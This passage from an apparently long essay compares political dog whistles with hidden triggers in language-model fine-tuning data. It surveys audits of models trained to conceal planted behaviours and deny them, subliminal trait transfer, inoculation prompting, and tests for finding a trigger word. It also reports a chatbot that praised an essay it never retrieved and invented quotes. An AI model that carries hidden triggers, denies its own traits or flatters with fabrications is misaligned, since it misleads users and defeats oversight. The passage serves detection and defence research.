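Only about 5% of the 1,055 alarms would be right, and the agent would miss 44 harmful jobs. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 would raise the share of correct alarms to 36%.

The true false-alarm rate could easily be higher than 1%. One mistake in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a rate of about 5%, and at that rate only 1% of alarms would be right. These audits also weren't independent, because they repeatedly covered the same five jobs, whose datasets can't represent everything that customers might upload.

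A company could use the alarms to decide which jobs to examine more closely. A second audit of the flagged jobs would leave about 32 harmful and 10 harmless ones if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, so roughly three in four alarms would be right. But an agent that mistakes a protein dataset for bad medical advice will probably do so again. A person who knows some biology would be more useful at that stage, and would have about 1,000 cases to review instead of 100,000.

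### Investigating a model without its data

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often can't see the data its maker trained it on. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much an investigator can find out without that data. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions, for example, became far more peppy as a conversation went on, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

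The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. When it used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations.

The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued without the usual chat format. The tool did not help when the investigator had to write these beginnings itself, and the investigator never tried to do so in two-thirds of the investigations.

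Another tool had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the training method, but ordinary conversation rarely revealed it. The user messages a model writes can therefore reveal the marker for a behaviour even when nobody asks about it. The same approach might recover the name Michael from the German-speaking model.

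Success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were fairly easy to investigate, and the best tool succeeded with more than 80% of them. Models trained on examples of the behaviour, and given the stronger training against confessing, were much harder. The average success rate for these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Customers mostly fine-tune on examples, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to their models.

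More evidence did not always help the investigator. In one set of tests, the researchers added a steering vector meant to make the models more honest, but the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator also received summaries describing the rising enthusiasm of the model that grew peppier, but mistook it for flattery.

*AuditBench* does not measure false alarms. Every model had something to find, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed. The 58.0% therefore can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2%. An investigator that always makes ten accusations would be of little use to a company whose models are mostly harmless.

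### Comparing the model before and after training

A model's replies may give no sign of what it has learned. The model trained only on Michael's lists never answered in German, but its internal state had moved slightly toward German. Researchers can look for such changes by running the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracting one internal state from the other.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Julian Minder and others that gave this kind of comparison to an agent, which then identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. The method requires the internal states of both models but not the training data. A company that runs a fine-tuning service has access to those states, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet does not.

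Knowing what the training data is about may not reveal what the model learned from it. A comparison might show that GPT-4.1 was trained on text about birds without showing that it now answers as if it were in a different century. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal state. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this may make their test models easier to examine than models whose faults developed more gradually in broader training.

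Another approach is to monitor a model's parameters during training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research by Fierro and Roger that checks whether the parameters are moving in a direction already associated with misalignment. This can give a warning before anyone has questioned the model, but so far the evidence comes only from models with about seven billion parameters. It would also miss a trait whose direction nobody has measured.

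*AuditBench* doesn't settle how well such comparisons work, because most of its internal tools analyzed only the fine-tuned model. Those tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

### Forecasting the result before training

All these audits come after the company has created the model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict the outcome of training from the data alone. They collected more than 5,000 cases, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. For each case, a forecaster estimated the probability that training one of the models on one of the datasets would clearly increase one kind of misbehaviour, and by more than harmless training does.

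The researchers measured the effect of training by giving the models multiple-choice questions before and after it. In one question, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments. Three answers advise caution or balance, and the misaligned one praises the user's instinct.

Language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Their AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and models that predicted the effect of training on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers' own system divided the problem into parts. One model searched the dataset and wrote a report, and another used the report to score how the data might affect the trained model. The system then combined four numbers:

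- how often this misbehaviour had increased in earlier training runs;
- how consistently the data pushed towards it;
- how strongly the data pushed towards misbehaviour of any kind; and
- how often the original model already showed it.

A logistic regression turned a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, using the same S-shaped formula as the toy model of "blick". The researchers fitted the weights on 12 weaker models, then tested the regression on the five strongest models and on datasets not used in the fitting, where the AUC was 0.801.

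The system's probabilities were also useful in themselves. The Brier score measures their accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if misbehaviour increased, 0 if not), so lower is better. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. The system scored 0.134. Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the system, with an AUC of 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant 22% forecast, with a Brier score of 0.206.

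Nearly all the weight went to the third number, the general push towards misbehaviour. This fits the finding that narrow faults tend to spread, but it also shows that the system would miss harmful data with no readable misbehaviour, such as the lists of numbers in which Cloud and colleagues' reader models found nothing. The harmful datasets in the test all contained readable examples, even though the researchers had chosen ones that got past a monitor.

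#### Removing the examples responsible

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which examples to remove from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They took 1,000 conversations that had passed OpenAI's moderation and trained four models on different versions of this set. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the forecast-filtered data added the least misalignment in three models and tied with using an ordinary classifier as the filter in the fourth. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

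The benefit of filtering was also unclear in open conversation. An automated auditor talked to versions of GPT-4.1 and scored their misbehaviour. The score rose by 0.09 after training on the forecast-filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full dataset, with overlapping margins of error. It rose by 0.21 after training on a random half of the data. Random deletion shouldn't make the remaining examples more harmful, so the 0.04 difference between the filtered and full datasets may well be noise.

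#### Predicting how far a known trait will spread

A developer who has noticed a trait on one subject may be able to predict how often it will appear on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one subject, then tested them on other subjects. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to the line

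Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 10% into −1.28. Suppose, for a model that learned to be rude about cooking, that α is −1 and β is 0.6. If it is rude in 10% of its answers about cooking, the formula predicts rudeness in 4% of its answers about gardening. At 50% and 90% for cooking, the predictions for gardening are 16% and 41%.

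A line fitted to four of the models typically explained 94% of the variation in the fifth for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. The method needs measurements from earlier models and can't find a trait that nobody has thought to measure.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that training a model for less time made the trait spread less, but mostly because the model had learned it less well. This makes early stopping look less promising than it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's results, though the two studies measured different things. A model can master writing insecure code before it misbehaves elsewhere, while a trait such as giving unsafe advice may start to spread as soon as the model learns it. Training only the last three layers did reduce the spread of unsafe advice, but not of flattery.

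### Naming the unwanted trait during training

Sometimes a developer knows that a dataset teaches an unwanted trait but still needs the rest of what it teaches. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the trait. If the useful answers happen to be rude, the instruction might be "Be rude". The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

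This can work because training corrects a model only to the extent that its prediction was wrong. Without an instruction, the toy model from the "blick" example gave "Ugh" a probability of 0.10, and the correction was proportional to the gap of 0.90. If an instruction to be rude had already raised the probability to 0.95, the gap would have been 0.05 and the correction 18 times smaller. Training would then have done little to push the model toward being ruder in general.

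The results fit this explanation. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), only instructions that mentioned the unwanted behaviour prevented emergent misalignment. An irrelevant phrase did not work, and neither did a very similar instruction that left the behaviour out. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1 mini. Early signs suggest that it also works against subliminal learning, but a developer would have to know about the fondness for owls to name it.

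Inoculation can also leave the trait in the model and tie it to particular prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes researchers inoculating models that training had led to identify as Hitler. They used an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. Afterwards, the models never identified as Hitler in ordinary use, but did so in 90% of answers when the researchers restored the instruction. Misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2% without an instruction, but reached 13% with some other instructions. With a different inoculation instruction, even a request to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant made misalignment more common.

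Nobody would use a made-up word by accident, but prompts without it can still make a model misbehave more. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested such a word in an extra stage of training before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model misbehaved more with three prompts that did not contain the word than with the default prompt. Before that fine-tuning, its rate of misbehavior was equally low with all four prompts.

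The prompts that bring a trait back don't need to resemble the original instruction in meaning, and some even ask for the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt recovers more of the trait if it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the original instruction produced. Developers with access to those states could choose test prompts by this similarity instead of guessing which innocent-looking words might bring the trait back.

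## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The study of dog whistles can help people who check training data only if the two problems are alike in ways that matter for detection. They are most alike in how an association forms. The biggest difference is that a dataset may have no equivalent of the speaker and community of listeners that a politician's coded phrase has.

### Two audiences for the same text

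Only churchgoers heard a hymn in George W. Bush's speech. Similarly, a filter and a model can process the same file with different results. A filter would have had no reason to reject Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers for Michael, but those lists helped teach a model to answer him in German. The premise that coded text has two audiences requires only this difference, which several experiments have found.

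But training changes the model, whereas a voter who decodes a phrase usually held the relevant attitude already. Quaranto cites Drakulich and colleagues' analysis of survey data from the 2016 American election. Among all respondents, warm feelings towards the police were not significantly related to how people voted. Among those with high racial resentment, support for the police did affect whether they chose Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton. Drakulich and colleagues take this as evidence that Trump's talk of "law and order" worked as a dog whistle. A survey can't show that the phrase changed anyone's vote, but the result fits the priming experiments, in which coded messages made existing attitudes matter more.

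People can also decode a message without accepting it. A journalist who knows the history of "law and order" may recognize the racial message and be repelled by it. Fine-tuning often doesn't separate decoding from accepting. For example, the examples that linked Michael with German also made the model answer him in German.

Much of this difference disappears if we compare training with the years in which the churchgoers learned the hymn, rather than with the evening of the speech. Singing the hymn led them to link the phrase with worship, and Bush's speech then drew on that link. Similarly, a model acquires its association in fine-tuning, and a user's request may later trigger it. Fine-tuning also builds on what a model can already do, as a speech builds on attitudes voters already have. The model that answered Michael in German could write German before fine-tuning.

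A filter for training data is therefore like someone who inspects hymn books for political messages before anyone has given the speech that borrows from them, so there are none to find. A moderator has an easier task because she sees the coded word in use. Testing a trained model with many kinds of request resembles moderation more than filtering does.

### Patterns of use and shared expectations

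The hymn's associations came from use, and next-token training likewise picks up which words tend to go together. But many human codes also depend on what people expect of one another.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of how such expectations can keep a code in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes his example from the American Revolution. A sexton sees whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and either goes home or warns people that the soldiers are coming by land or by sea. Two lanterns don't resemble the sea, so using one for sea and two for land would work just as well as the reverse. In the table, 1 means that Revere gives the right warning when the soldiers come, and 0 means that he gives the wrong one.

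| | Revere takes two lanterns to mean "by sea" | Revere takes two lanterns to mean "by land" |
|---|---|---|
| The sexton hangs two for "by sea" and one for "by land" | 1 | 0 |
| The sexton hangs two for "by land" and one for "by sea" | 0 | 1 |

Neither man gains by switching codes alone. Lewis generalised this into a definition. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if, each time,

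- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all follow it, as long as at least all but one do; and
- everyone would prefer that all follow some alternative, as long as at least all but one followed that.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

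According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Robert Stalnaker drew on Lewis's work when he introduced common ground as a feature of everyday conversation. Information that several people have is common ground only if they also know that they share it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately emails the same news to Barney. Neither man knows that the other has been told, so the news is not common ground. It would have been if she had written to them jointly.

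Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) starts from the idea that speakers normally expect hearers to recognise what they are trying to communicate. Deliberate overt dog whistles depend on this expectation with only part of the audience. If Bush's line was deliberate, he expected churchgoers to know the hymn and to realise that he knew it too. Other listeners wrongly assumed that they shared all the background to the sentence.

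A model needs no such arrangement with anyone. Its association with "Michael" works even if every other model treats that as an ordinary name, whereas the sexton's code is useless unless Revere also uses it. A marker can be a word as new as "blick", used in one dataset and never again, but Quaranto's definition requires coded speech to recur among different speakers. Separate training runs can also produce different internal changes, as Wang and colleagues found with their five dissimilar steering vectors.

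Human languages seem to need a community from the beginning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children at a newly expanded school started with home-sign systems, the gestures they had developed with their families. Within two cohorts, these had become a language with hierarchical structure. The innovations came from signers who had joined the community as young children.

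This difference matters for detection because researchers often find new code words by following their use through a community. They can't do this with a marker that exists in only one file, because nobody has argued about it in a newspaper and a search for it elsewhere would find nothing.

#### A difference of degree

However, people don't always need shared expectations to learn a word's connotation. Readers who consider "cause" neutral can't expect one another to find it unpleasant. The word's semantic prosody therefore fails Lewis's test for a convention, even though it affects their judgement.

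Some philosophers also think Lewis's definition of convention is too strict. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one, and he argued that the language is still conventional. Ruth Millikan went further and defined a convention as a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent, even if they conform without thinking. People reproduce a pattern, in this sense, when a different original would have led them to produce a different copy.

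A fine-tuned model partly fits Millikan's definition. If Michael's lists had come from a model instructed to answer in French, the newly trained model would presumably have answered him in French. But Millikan's patterns spread through a population, while this one stays in a single model unless someone trains others on its output.

Cailin O'Connor argues that almost everything is at least a little conventional. On that view, the connotation of "cause" and the sexton's lanterns are conventional to different degrees, and a model's marker is among the least conventional. The premise about patterns of use therefore holds well for connotations, which people can acquire without relying on anyone else, but less well for overt codes such as "wonder-working power", which a speaker can use deliberately only by counting on hearers to recognise them.

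Influence may also run from models to people. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's use of words changes when its members read and repeat what models write. If enough people picked up a model's odd use of a word, an association that began in one dataset could become a convention.

### Whether a model's words have meaning

A word can have a second meaning for a model only if it already has a first, and philosophers disagree about whether words mean anything to a model. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. A model can process millions of sentences about apples without ever seeing or tasting one.

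In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a word can refer to something its user has never encountered. They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, when in fact Kurt Gödel did. If Luke repeats the sentence, he makes a false statement about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would not refer to anyone.

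On this view, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model that trains on the sentence receives a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model belongs to the community in the right way, but they think this is the question to ask, not whether the model has met Peano.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look for meaning in a word's outside connections. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of this kind are too centred on humans to apply to AI unchanged.

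Others hold that history is not enough without intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. If a model wrote the sentence without any intention, nothing would settle the word's meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, because even the choice between British and Canadian English can depend on what a speaker intends.

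They accept that people can borrow another speaker's meaning. For example, Sita might report that someone mentioned a bat even if she doesn't know which kind the person meant. A defender of models could say that models borrow the meaning of all their words this way, but a model can also write a sentence about a bat that no one has written before.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) think social conventions give a chatbot's sentences their ordinary meaning even if it has no mind, so meaning does not require intentions. They discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT, which praised an essay it had not retrieved and later quoted lines she had not written. We can call these replies false only if we take the words in their ordinary sense.

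Language-processing researchers have also been divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half agreed that it could. The paper also describes a theory by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that meaning lies largely in the relations between concepts, which a model can learn from text.

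#### What each view implies for coded words

These arguments are mostly about the words a model writes, while a marker is usually a word in the text the model receives. The arguments still affect what we can claim from the comparison with dog whistles.

If Bender and Koller or Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, "Michael" has no second meaning for the German-speaking model. The comparison with overt dog whistles then fails, because an overt dog whistle conveys a message that somebody grasps. Covert dog whistles remain comparable, since they only have to affect what people do.

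Mandelkern and Linzen's view strengthens the comparison for words that models learn from people. A model that writes "law and order" would resemble the candidate who repeats the phrase without knowing its past, because earlier speakers gave the phrase both uses. But "blick" has no earlier speakers, so a model can't inherit a meaning for it. Their view also separates what a word refers to from what its user associates with it. Fine-tuning can link "Michael" with German without changing who the name refers to.

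The comparison is strongest on Piantadosi and Hill's view that changing a word's relations to other concepts changes its meaning. On that view, a model that came to connect "Michael" closely with German could have learned a second meaning for the name, in nearly the full sense.

Stone and Stojnić's view matters more for testing. If a model outputs the sentence "I treat all users alike," the sentence is meaningful and may be false. A tester can understand it in the ordinary way but shouldn't rely on it as a report of how the model works.

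Testers can study a model's associations before philosophers agree on whether those associations count as meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Ellie Pavlick's argument that researchers should settle such questions partly by studying what models represent internally. Clarke and colleagues similarly measured how far the name "Michael" moved a model's internal state towards German, and their result is the same whether or not one calls that association a meaning.

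### Who intends, who understands and who can deny

A filter that misses a dog whistle, as Google's Perspective seemed to, resembles a listener who doesn't know the code. But a dog whistle also has a speaker and other listeners who know the code, and their counterparts in training are harder to find.

Quaranto cites "friend of Dorothy", a phrase that gay people have used to identify themselves safely to others who would understand. The table compares it with two training datasets. In the first, a hypothetical customer deliberately writes a file that will make a model respond in German to one name. In the second, a developer trains a new model on lists of numbers without knowing that the model that generated them had a preference for owls.

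| | Who intends the hidden lesson or message | Who understands it | Who can deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friend of Dorothy" | The speaker | The speaker and hearers who know the phrase | The speaker |
| The customer's file | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| The owl-loving model's lists | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody has a message to deny |

The customer can behave much like a politician, pointing to the harmless lines in the file and saying they were only meant to teach a model to continue lists. The trained model doesn't intend a message or disown one, though it may give a false answer about its habits, as Sheshadri and colleagues' models often did after being trained not to confess. But a tester can ignore the answer and measure how often the model replies in German.

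The comparison does not fail just because no one intends a hidden message, since people can also dog-whistle unintentionally. The owl example is more unusual because no one receives a message either. It resembles covert dog whistles and has little in common with "friend of Dorothy".

Deniability also matters less to a company than to a voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on common ground describes a driver who has been speeding and asks a police officer, "is there any way we can settle this right now?" Both understand that the driver is offering a bribe, but the officer would struggle to prove it. If Language Log is right, many dog whistles now work like this. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can refuse to release a model that behaves badly without proving what the customer meant. The customer's intentions matter only if the company wants to punish someone.

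A more serious problem is that a filter may fail even when it has the relevant knowledge. The linguist Mark Liberman could recognise the hymn as soon as a colleague told him about it. But Cloud and colleagues' reader models could not reliably find the trait in the lists of numbers, and knowing more about owls would not have helped them.

Comparing a filter to an unaware listener works only for patterns somebody could recognise, such as the archaic bird names, and not for subliminal learning.

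### What carries over to detection

When coded language is rare, most of the posts that moderators flag can be false alarms, and the same applies to rare hidden connotations in training data. Moderators also check a post's author and replies, which is harder to do with training data because a dataset may include neither.

Datasets are easier to investigate in one respect, however, because a company can train two identical copies of a model on files that differ only in the suspect word. Nobody can find out how Americans would have heard Bush's speech if none of them had ever sung the hymn. Albertson could change the phrase in an experiment, but had to compare Pentecostals with the general public, and these groups differ in many other ways.

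Suppose testers suspect the name "Michael" in a file. They would train one copy of the original model on the file as it is and another on a version without the name. They would give both copies the same requests, some from Michael and some from other users, and count the German replies. They should keep the rest of the file unchanged, because Michael's lists didn't have this effect without the contrasting lists.

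The earlier regression with two features shows what they might find. It had ten examples with the marker and the trait, and 90 with neither. If the testers remove the marker, all 100 examples look alike except that ten show the trait. With *t* for the task's weight, the quantity to minimise is

10(1 − *t*)² + 90*t*² + *t*²,

which is lowest at *t* = 10/101, or about 0.10.

| Predicted amount of the trait | Trained with the marker | Trained without the marker |
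|---|---|---|
| Request contains the marker | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Request does not contain it | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The marker makes a difference of 0.90 in one model and none in the other, which is good evidence that it matters. But removing it also spreads a little of the trait to requests from people other than Michael. Testers who checked only Michael's requests would see a large improvement and miss this. A real model might not behave like the regression, so testers would have to measure both kinds of request.

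Training also varies from run to run, so one comparison isn't enough. Egler and colleagues give an average price of $120 per fine-tuning job, so three runs with the word and three without would cost $720. This is affordable for one suspect word but not for every word in a large file.

If there are 64 suspect words, testers could remove half of them and see whether the marker's effect disappears. If it does, the marker is among the words they removed, and otherwise it is among the rest. Repeating this with whichever half contains the marker would identify it in six rounds, since 2⁶ = 64. This only works if a single word is responsible and the testers already know which trait and which requests to check. Somebody also has to draw up the list of suspect words, which is where people who are used to looking for coded language might help most.

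Other methods from the study of dog whistles apply more directly. A tester can replace a suspect word with one that has a similar meaning, as White did with "inner city", and use requests from people with other names as a control group that should show no effect.

#### What happens after someone finds the word

Journalists may weaken a dog whistle by exposing it, though the evidence is mixed. A voter who learns the phrase's coded meaning can at least try to resist it. Adding a marker word to a filter's list, however, only lets the filter reject new files that contain it. A model already trained on the word keeps the association in its parameters.

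The company could also block the word in users' requests. That would stop the word from having its effect, but experiments on inoculation prompting show that quite different prompts can sometimes bring a trait back. Retraining the original model without the examples responsible is more thorough. The company would then have to test the new model, because removing only the word can spread the trait.

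People's associations can be stubborn too, like the flat-hunter's dislike of "cosy". But a company that kept the original model can start again from it, an option political campaigners don't have with an electorate. Knowledge of coded speech therefore helps with detection, by informing experimental methods and the arithmetic of false alarms, but gives little guidance on repairing a model.

### The comparison, feature by feature

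A feature is "shared" if it applies to coded political language and training data in much the same way, and "partly shared" if it applies to only some datasets or in a weaker form.

| Feature of coded political language | What happens with training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the audience miss what others pick up | A filter can pass examples that change a model | Shared |
| The words look ordinary | A marker can be a common name | Shared |
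| Associations can form through patterns of use | Training picks up which words and replies occur together | Shared |
| It can happen without anyone intending it | A developer can pass on an older model's trait by accident | Shared |
| Most alarms can be false when coded uses are rare | The same is true when harmful datasets are rare | Shared |
| Hearers usually hold the attitude already | A model may already have the ability or tendency, but training changes when it appears | Partly shared |
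| Different speakers use the same code | Models can learn human codes, but a new marker may exist in only one file | Partly shared |
| The speaker can deny the second meaning | A person who supplied the data can, but the model has no message to disown | Partly shared |
| An outsider can learn to recognise the code | This works for readable patterns, but readers have not reliably found traits in lists of numbers | Partly shared |
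| The author and the replies provide context | A company may know its customer, but other datasets can lack both | Partly shared |
| Shared expectations keep an overt code in use | A model's association needs no agreement with anyone | Absent |
| Public explanation may weaken the effect | Listing the word in a filter does not change a trained model | Absent |
| Nobody can rerun events with an audience that never learned the code | Testers can train identical copies with and without the word | Absent |
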